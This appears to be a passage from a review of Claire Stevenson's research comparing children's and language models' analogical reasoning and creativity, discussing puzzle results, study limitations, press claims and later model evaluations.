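Computers store each character as a number, its Unicode value. The researchers noticed that the Greek letters follow the order of these numbers but their symbols did not, so they put the symbols in Unicode order and tested the models again on 25 puzzles per condition.

| Model | Latin | Symbols, original order | Symbols, Unicode order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 84% | 40% | 72% |
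| Gemma-2 27B | 64% | 4% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 60% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 72% | 20% | 28% |

The paper reports that Claude and Gemma improved somewhat when the symbols were reordered, but that the main finding still holds. That is true of the four models together, but it understates Claude's improvement. Reordering closed most of Claude's gap, and the remaining 12 points are within the margin of error for so few puzzles.

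This result partly supports Stevenson's view that models depend on familiar material. The rules and symbols were the same, and a child would hardly notice the new order, but Claude did much better when the list followed an order that may have appeared in its training data. But Claude's low score in the main experiment can't show that it is generally unable to solve analogies with symbols, because it solved most of them once the order changed. It's also unclear whether Unicode explains the Greek results, since the models were given the letters' names rather than the Greek characters.

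### Literal and partial answers

When a b changes to a c, the rule could also be "replace the last letter with c", which turns g h into g c. The researchers counted such literal answers as errors because people tend to prefer the other rule, though they acknowledge that both are valid. No child or adult gave a literal answer, but the models did in 5% (Claude) to 21% (Gemma) of all their responses.

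Counting literal answers as correct would raise GPT-4o's score from 65% to 78% over all 15 puzzles, compared with 66% for the children. The paper doesn't break these answers down by alphabet, so they could explain much of GPT-4o's drop on the symbols. But they would account for only about 24 points of Llama's 52-point drop, even if Llama gave all its literal answers on the symbol puzzles.

Claude's most common mistake was to apply only part of a rule, such as answering g h h when the expected answer was g i i. Stevenson's earlier work found that children make this kind of mistake when a problem overloads them, but the children in this study made it much less often than Claude.

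The researchers also counted how many characters they would have to insert, delete or replace to correct each wrong answer. Children's wrong answers needed more changes than the models' did. Where the correct answer was "l l n n", three children wrote "m m", while six runs of GPT-4o gave "l m m n". The researchers suggest that some children may have resorted to strategies that don't involve analogy. Children succeeded more often on the symbols, but the models' wrong answers were often partly right.

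### How far this answers the counting objection

Webb and colleagues attributed GPT-4's failures on shuffled alphabets to poor counting. Stevenson's puzzles need much less counting. Only one of the five involves moving two places, so an inability to count two places could lower a model's score by at most 20 points per alphabet. The scores of GPT-4o, Gemma and Llama fell by 37, 46 and 52 points. Claude's fell by 22, so this inability could explain nearly all of its drop.

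However, the objection was also about judging the distance between two given letters, and Stevenson and colleagues only asked the models to name neighbours. A model might correctly name the symbol after `@` and still fail to recognise that `@` and `%` are neighbours when it sees one change to the other. The follow-up tests therefore rule out the simplest version of the objection but not this one. Asking the models how far apart two symbols are would have helped, as would letting them use code.

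The researchers discuss GPT-4's success with code and reply that children solve such puzzles very differently. They are surely right, but this difference doesn't show whether the model is reasoning.

### Limits of the design

The most serious limitation is that the models could not reason in writing. The researchers told them to give only the answer and capped each response at 10 tokens (words or pieces of words). They wanted to treat models and people alike, so they gave the models the same instructions they had spoken to the children. But a child can look along the list and work silently as long as necessary, while a model under these conditions has to start its answer immediately. Written reasoning helped GPT-4 somewhat in Webb and colleagues' experiment, so the cap probably explains part of the gap for models of that period. It would matter more for later models that reason at length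 before they answer.

The models also received a worked example (if a changes to b, then j changes to k) that people had to solve themselves as practice. But the adults got a different example with feedback and the children got a demonstration in person, which reduced the models' advantage. Any extra help the models got can't explain why they did worse.

The children all came from one urban Montessori school, where the younger groups don't use tablets or computers. Children elsewhere might score quite differently, so the study doesn't show that 8-year-olds in general get two thirds of these puzzles right. The finding about transfer is more reliable because it compares the same children across alphabets. Two children accidentally submitted blank answers in the Latin alphabet, and the researchers kept them in the sample. This slightly lowered the children's Latin score and may account for part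 of the apparent rise from 62% to 67%.

Larger models generally did better than smaller ones, especially on the symbols. This gives some reason to expect later models to do better still, though it doesn't show that they would match people.

### What Stevenson said in December 2025

The University of Amsterdam announced in a news release that "children easily defeated AI", with children scoring 67% and AI 34%. Both figures cover only the puzzles in symbols, and the 34% is the average of the four models. In the Latin alphabet, the models averaged 73% and the children 62%. Over all 15 puzzles, GPT-4o and the children scored almost the same.

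The release also said that the children "even performed better" in the unfamiliar alphabet, but the paper reports that they performed similarly across the alphabets.

The paper's abstract says that "these LLMs" still struggle with robust, human-like transfer, while the release refers to "four of today's leading AI models" and a fundamental difference between human and artificial reasoning. All four models were from 2024, and by December 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI had newer ones, including models that reason at length before answering. Gemma-2 27B was a mid-sized open model, never a leading one, and without it the average on the symbols would have been 40%.

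Stevenson's comments were also broad. She said that AI models lack the insight that an alphabet is an ordered sequence, and that they appear unable to apply the underlying structure once the context changes. This is a reasonable description of how these four models handled the symbols, though Claude's results with the reordered list complicate it. But she was describing AI models in general, which goes beyond what the experiment tested.

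The broader claim comes partly from the paper itself, not only from the university's press office. In the discussion, Stevenson and colleagues agree with an earlier argument that robust analogical transfer is uniquely human, and they say their results add to the evidence casting doubt on whether these models reason at all. They then ask, without answering, whether generalising to unfamiliar domains is what separates human from artificial general intelligence. The press release is also hedged, describing flexible transfer as a hallmark of human intelligence "at least for now". An undated NIAS profile, *Claire Stevenson*, attributes to her the milder view that analogical reasoning is only just beginning to emerge in language models.

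### Later models

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the three-alphabet test on models from 2025 or 2026. In May 2026, Donvito and Lieto wrote in *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* that the literature contained no systematic assessment of systems as recent as GPT-5.2 on analogy and metaphor. The evidence about newer models therefore comes from other tasks.

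The closest match is an experiment in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), which used letter strings in the ordinary alphabet. After two examples, a Gemma model and the small Qwen3-4B could mostly move the last letter forwards (a b c to a b d). Moving the first letter backwards (b c d to a c d) was much harder. Gemma got the changed letter right 23.6% of the time, although it always copied the unchanged last letter. This resembles the difference between forwards and backwards moves that Stevenson's group found, and it appeared even in a familiar alphabet. But results from small models are weak evidence of what the strongest ones can do.

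Larger models do well on more conventional analogies. *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports scores of 83% to 91% for models trained to reason, with Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 scoring highest. These problems didn't use invented symbols, so they don't test far transfer as Stevenson's do. On the far analogies in *ARCANA* (2026), GPT-5.2 got about 19% right and Claude Opus 4.5 about 2%. *ARCANA* scored people and models by different measures, so their results can't be compared directly.

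Some newer models still give a familiar kind of answer where it no longer fits. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) compared riddles that depend on a trick with versions that have no trick. On the versions without a trick, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 99% to 30% and the older GPT-4.1 from about 94% to 47%, and most models kept giving inventive solutions when a plain one would do. This is fairly strong evidence of pattern matching. But Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 98% to 91%, while its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, fell from 97% to 48%. So not all language models have this weakness, and Gemini largely lost it between versions.

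*Grounding Before Generalizing* (2026) examined transfer more directly, using environments that shared a causal structure. People used what they had learned as soon as they entered a new environment. The AI models either benefited only after exploring it or didn't benefit at all. This supports Stevenson's claim that people transfer structure more readily, though according to the paper, the delay may partly reflect how models learn from the examples in a prompt.

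### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The day after its release, following several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

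This is hard to reconcile with the general claim that AI models mainly recognise patterns in situations they already know. Mathematicians had looked for a proof for more than 160 years, so Claude can't have retrieved one from its training data. Even if it recombined familiar methods, human mathematicians do that too, and adapting known methods to an unsolved problem is a large part of what people usually mean by mathematical reasoning.

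However, the task was very different from Stevenson's. Her models had one attempt to give a short, immediate answer. Someone working on a proof can find a mistake and start again, and only the final version has to be right. An expert also guided Claude, and number theory has an enormous literature that a model can learn from, so much of the material was familiar even though the problem was unsolved. Stevenson's symbol list, by contrast, combined an easy rule with unfamiliar material.

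A model could therefore help prove the Riemann hypothesis and still make mistakes with an invented alphabet when it has to answer immediately. It is not yet known whether current models make those mistakes, but researchers could easily find out by running the same 15 puzzles with and without the 10-token cap.

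## What Stevenson's creativity tests show about models

Stevenson's analogy puzzles each have an expected answer, but she has also given models open-ended tasks, such as thinking of new uses for a fork, completing a drawing or writing a very short story. Psychologists usually define creativity as the ability to produce things that are both original and useful, so neither nonsense nor clichés count.

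Stevenson links creativity to analogy because an analogy can connect subjects that seem unrelated. In her 2021 interview with the University of Amsterdam, she imagined that an AI that had mastered analogies might find parallels between recovery from a disease and the fight against climate change. *A Minimal Theory of Creative Ability* (Stevenson, Baas and van der Maas, 2021) gives analogy a smaller role, as one of many mental abilities that people use to combine existing knowledge in new ways. The theory concerns these abilities and the ideas or works people produce, and is not meant to explain how people arrive at them.

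### GPT-3 and the Alternative Uses Test

The Alternative Uses Test asks for unusual uses of a common object. Stevenson, Smal and colleagues (2022), in *Putting GPT-3's Creativity to the (Alternative Uses) Test*, used a book, a fork and a tin can. They had answers from 42 Amsterdam students, who had spent two minutes on each object, and ran the test 144 times on GPT-3. After removing invalid answers, they had 774 from the students and 781 from GPT-3. For the tin can, one student suggested wallpaper (given enough cans) and "a reminder of Andy Warhol", while one GPT-3 list included a herb garden, a wind chime and a night light.

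Two judges rated each answer from 1 to 5 for originality, usefulness and surprise, without knowing where it came from. The researchers also calculated the semantic distance between each answer and the object. Software turns each text into a vector (a list of numbers representing its meaning), and the distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two vectors. Experts tend to give higher creativity ratings to answers that are further from the object in meaning.

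The students scored higher on originality (an estimated difference of 0.17), semantic distance (0.10) and, by a borderline margin, surprise (0.14). GPT-3 scored higher on usefulness, by 0.55. The researchers judged the students more creative because originality usually counts for more than usefulness in judgments of creativity. But GPT-3's lead on usefulness was about three times the students' lead on originality, so the conclusion depends heavily on that weighting. In both groups, the more original answers tended to be less useful, so the students and GPT-3 may have differed partly in their balance of originality and usefulness, rather than in how good their ideas were.

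The comparison was also uneven because the researchers had tuned GPT-3's instructions and settings to get creative answers, while the students received only brief instructions. GPT-3's training data may also have included such tests, since on some other creativity tests it gave answers that seemed to come word for word from journal articles or manuals.

Even for people, a high score on such a test is a weak sign of creative ability. Stevenson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which scores on such tests correlated with creative achievement at only 0.22.

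### Did models catch up?

In 2022, Stevenson's group wrote that it was "only a matter of time" before GPT-3 caught up on this task. Its successors did so within two years, as measured by average originality. Hubert, Awa and Zabelina (2024), in *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative*, found that GPT-4's answers were more original than those of 151 people. Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025), in *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?*, tested 14 models in early 2025. When prompted for creative ideas, every model beat the average person, with average scores between the 66th and 78th percentiles of human scores.

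These leads may be somewhat inflated. The review *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners* (2026) treats GPT-4's lead as an upper bound, because the test is older than the models and may have been in their training data. Carolus, Koch and Feng (2025) also report in *Time-on-task and instructions help humans to keep up with AI* that people can do better than they did in some of these comparisons.

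Models still fall short of the most creative people. In the study by Haase and colleagues, only 3 of the models' 1,061 responses reached the top 10% of human scores. The University of Toronto's *AI more creative than most* (2026) describes a similar pattern on another test, which involves listing words that are as different in meaning as possible. Models did better than the average person but clearly worse than highly creative people.

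Different models also tend to produce the same ideas. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) gave the Alternative Uses Test to 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. The semantic distance between answers from different companies' models fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest.

Moon, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots*, compared uses for a brick listed by 66 models and 240 people. People's lists departed much further from the common clusters of ideas. Bad ideas don't explain the difference, since human raters found the lists furthest from the models' answers slightly more original. Among people, lists that departed further from the common clusters also got higher scores from an automatic originality scorer (a standardised slope of 0.66), but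 this relationship was absent among models (−0.01). A model can evidently get a high originality score for ideas that many other models also produce.

So the 2022 forecast was right about average originality scores, which are mostly what Stevenson's group had compared. It would be wrong if taken to mean that models now match people's best ideas or the range of their ideas.

### Persistent and flexible search

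In *Characterising the Creative Process in Humans and Large Language Models*, Nath, Dayan and Stevenson (2024) developed an automatic way to distinguish persistent from flexible search. Someone listing uses for a brick is searching persistently if they stay with one kind of use, such as breaking a window, breaking a lock and cracking nuts, and flexibly if they switch between kinds, such as a dollhouse, an exercise weight and a coaster.

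The researchers gave 220 Amsterdam students ten minutes to list uses for a brick, ten minutes for a paperclip, and two minutes to name animals. Eight models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, did the same tasks 55 times each. Software sorted the answers into categories by meaning, 26 for the brick and 28 for the paperclip. The researchers counted a jump when an answer fell into a different category from the previous one and differed enough from it in meaning. They compared the first 18 answers in each list, which left about 100 people per object. Persistent people made 7 to 12 jumps with the objects, flexible people made 15 or more, and a third group fell mostly in between.

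When listing uses, models jumped about as often as people, but they were less consistent from one object to the other. The number of jumps for the brick correlated with the number for the paperclip at 0.42 in people and 0.22 in models. Llama and Gemini, for example, were mostly persistent with the brick and mostly flexible with the paperclip. When naming animals, models were far more persistent than people. The researchers had to leave out two models that only listed animals in alphabetical order.

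Persistent and flexible people came up with equally original ideas. Among models, flexible runs were more original. Overall, models were more original than people. The link between flexibility and originality in models is uncertain, because all 440 runs came from only eight models, and one or two models that were both flexible and original could have produced it. The originality scores came from an automatic scorer, and nobody rated usefulness. As Nath and colleagues point out, a useless idea such as using a brick as a ribbon would score well.

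The study is about the creative process only in a limited sense, because jumps show the order of ideas in a finished list but not how a person or model came up with them. A model could jump between categories because it had learned from varied lists of uses, or because it was looking for a new kind of use each time.

### Drawings

In *Pencils to Pixels*, Nath, del Cuvillo y Schröder and Stevenson (2025) compared 1,338 drawings by children, adults and DALL-E 2, an OpenAI image generator. The 148 children, aged 4 to 9, and 148 adults each made one drawing from each of three simple shapes. The other 450 drawings came from DALL-E 2, which received the same shapes with one of three prompts. One prompt described only the style, another also asked for everyday objects or scenes, and the third asked for living figures as well as the style. The researchers had to generate 1,350 images to get 450 valid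 ones, because two thirds left out the shape or added colour.

Two experts and two automatic tools scored the drawings for creativity. The table gives the average scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Source | Experts | Automatic tools |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged 4 to 6 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Children aged 7 to 9 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Adults | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| DALL-E 2, style only | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| DALL-E 2, objects or scenes | 0.36 | 0.62 |
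| DALL-E 2, living figures | 0.32 | 0.61 |

The experts ranked DALL-E 2 last, while the tools ranked it first. Nath and colleagues see bias in both rankings, with the experts favoring human drawings and the tools' scores favoring AI ones. However, the experts' scores are easier to defend. The experts gave higher scores to drawings that were easy to interpret and made good use of the shape, which DALL-E 2 managed only about half the time. The tools' scores depended strongly on how much ink a drawing contained, and DALL-E 2's drawings had the most.

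An expert also sorted the drawings into 253 categories by what they showed. Adults' drawings covered nearly half of the categories, children's about 30% and DALL-E 2's about 18%. But the study compared 148 adults with one image generator and three prompts, and a better prompt raised DALL-E 2's expert score from 0.21 to 0.36. It provides little evidence about newer image generators or about language models.

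### Short stories

*Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2024) compares 60 people with 60 models, rather than with a single model. Each person and model wrote four stories of up to five sentences. Every story had to include three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send", and avoid the obvious plot. After exclusions, 431 stories remained.

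The researchers first compared the stories with automatic measures. For example, they measured surprise by how much the meaning shifted from one sentence to the next, and diversity by how much a story differed from the others written for the same words. People's stories were more novel, surprising and diverse, while the models' stories were longer and had more complex sentences. The phrase "in the heart of the" appeared 33 times in the models' stories, but no five-word phrase appeared more than twice in the human ones.

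Three groups of judges then rated the stories for creativity on a five-point scale and guessed who had written them. The experts were two psychology graduate students with creative writing experience, the non-experts were 96 members of the public, and the model judges were Claude, Gemini and GPT-4.

| Judges | Human stories | Model stories | Correct guesses about the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.58 | 2.33 | 94% |
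| Non-experts | 2.45 | 3.65 | 81% |
| Models | 2.41 | 4.26 | 71% |

Ismayilzada and colleagues trust the experts more. Experts gave higher ratings to stories that differed from the rest, while the other two groups favoured stories with a wider variety of words. The experts may have marked down stories they recognised as AI-written, although the non-experts usually recognised them too and still preferred them.

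The number of stories each judge read may also explain part of the disagreement. Each expert rated all 431 stories, while the average non-expert rated about 14. The experts therefore saw the same phrases and themes many times, and a story that seems creative on its own may seem stale after a hundred similar ones. If so, the non-experts could be right about single stories and the experts about the whole collection.

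### What a high score shows

Even if models only recombine what they have learned, as critics often object, that isn't enough to deny them creativity, because people do it too. Stevenson and colleagues assume in their theory that all creativity relies on new combinations of existing knowledge and skills.

The Alternative Uses Test doesn't show how a model finds a combination, which is a more useful question. A solver might suggest using a tin can as a rattle because it noticed that the can is hollow and hard like other rattles, or because it remembered the idea from a craft website, and the score would be the same. Stevenson's verbal analogy research used a C-only test to find the puzzles that association alone could solve, but none of her creativity studies has a comparable control.

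In her papers, Stevenson accepts that models can produce creative work, with reservations about its quality and variety, but she doesn't claim that they have a creative process like people's. In the 2022 paper, she and her colleagues expected that models' answers might become indistinguishable from people's "although the creative process will be different". They argued that whether something is creative depends partly on the process that produced it, and that brute-force search doesn't count as a creative process, but they left open which processes do.

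This is consistent with Stevenson's doubts about reasoning, since a model could write an original list of uses without mapping any relations. The similarity of models' ideas also fits her view that models mainly recognise familiar patterns, but it is weak evidence. Companies train models to give answers people approve of, which may narrow their ideas without affecting their ability to reason. Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) suggest in *Beyond Divergent Creativity* that such training makes models' output more appropriate but less creative. In their tests, advanced models often favoured appropriate answers over novel ones, while smaller models were often more creative.

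In Stevenson's theory, creativity is intelligence multiplied by expertise, so a solver with no intelligence would have no creativity. This makes it harder to accept that a model's products are creative while denying that the model has any intelligence. The theory is about differences between people and may not apply to models. Even if it does, intelligence in this theory includes many abilities besides analogy, so a creative product wouldn't show that the model had reasoned by analogy to produce it.
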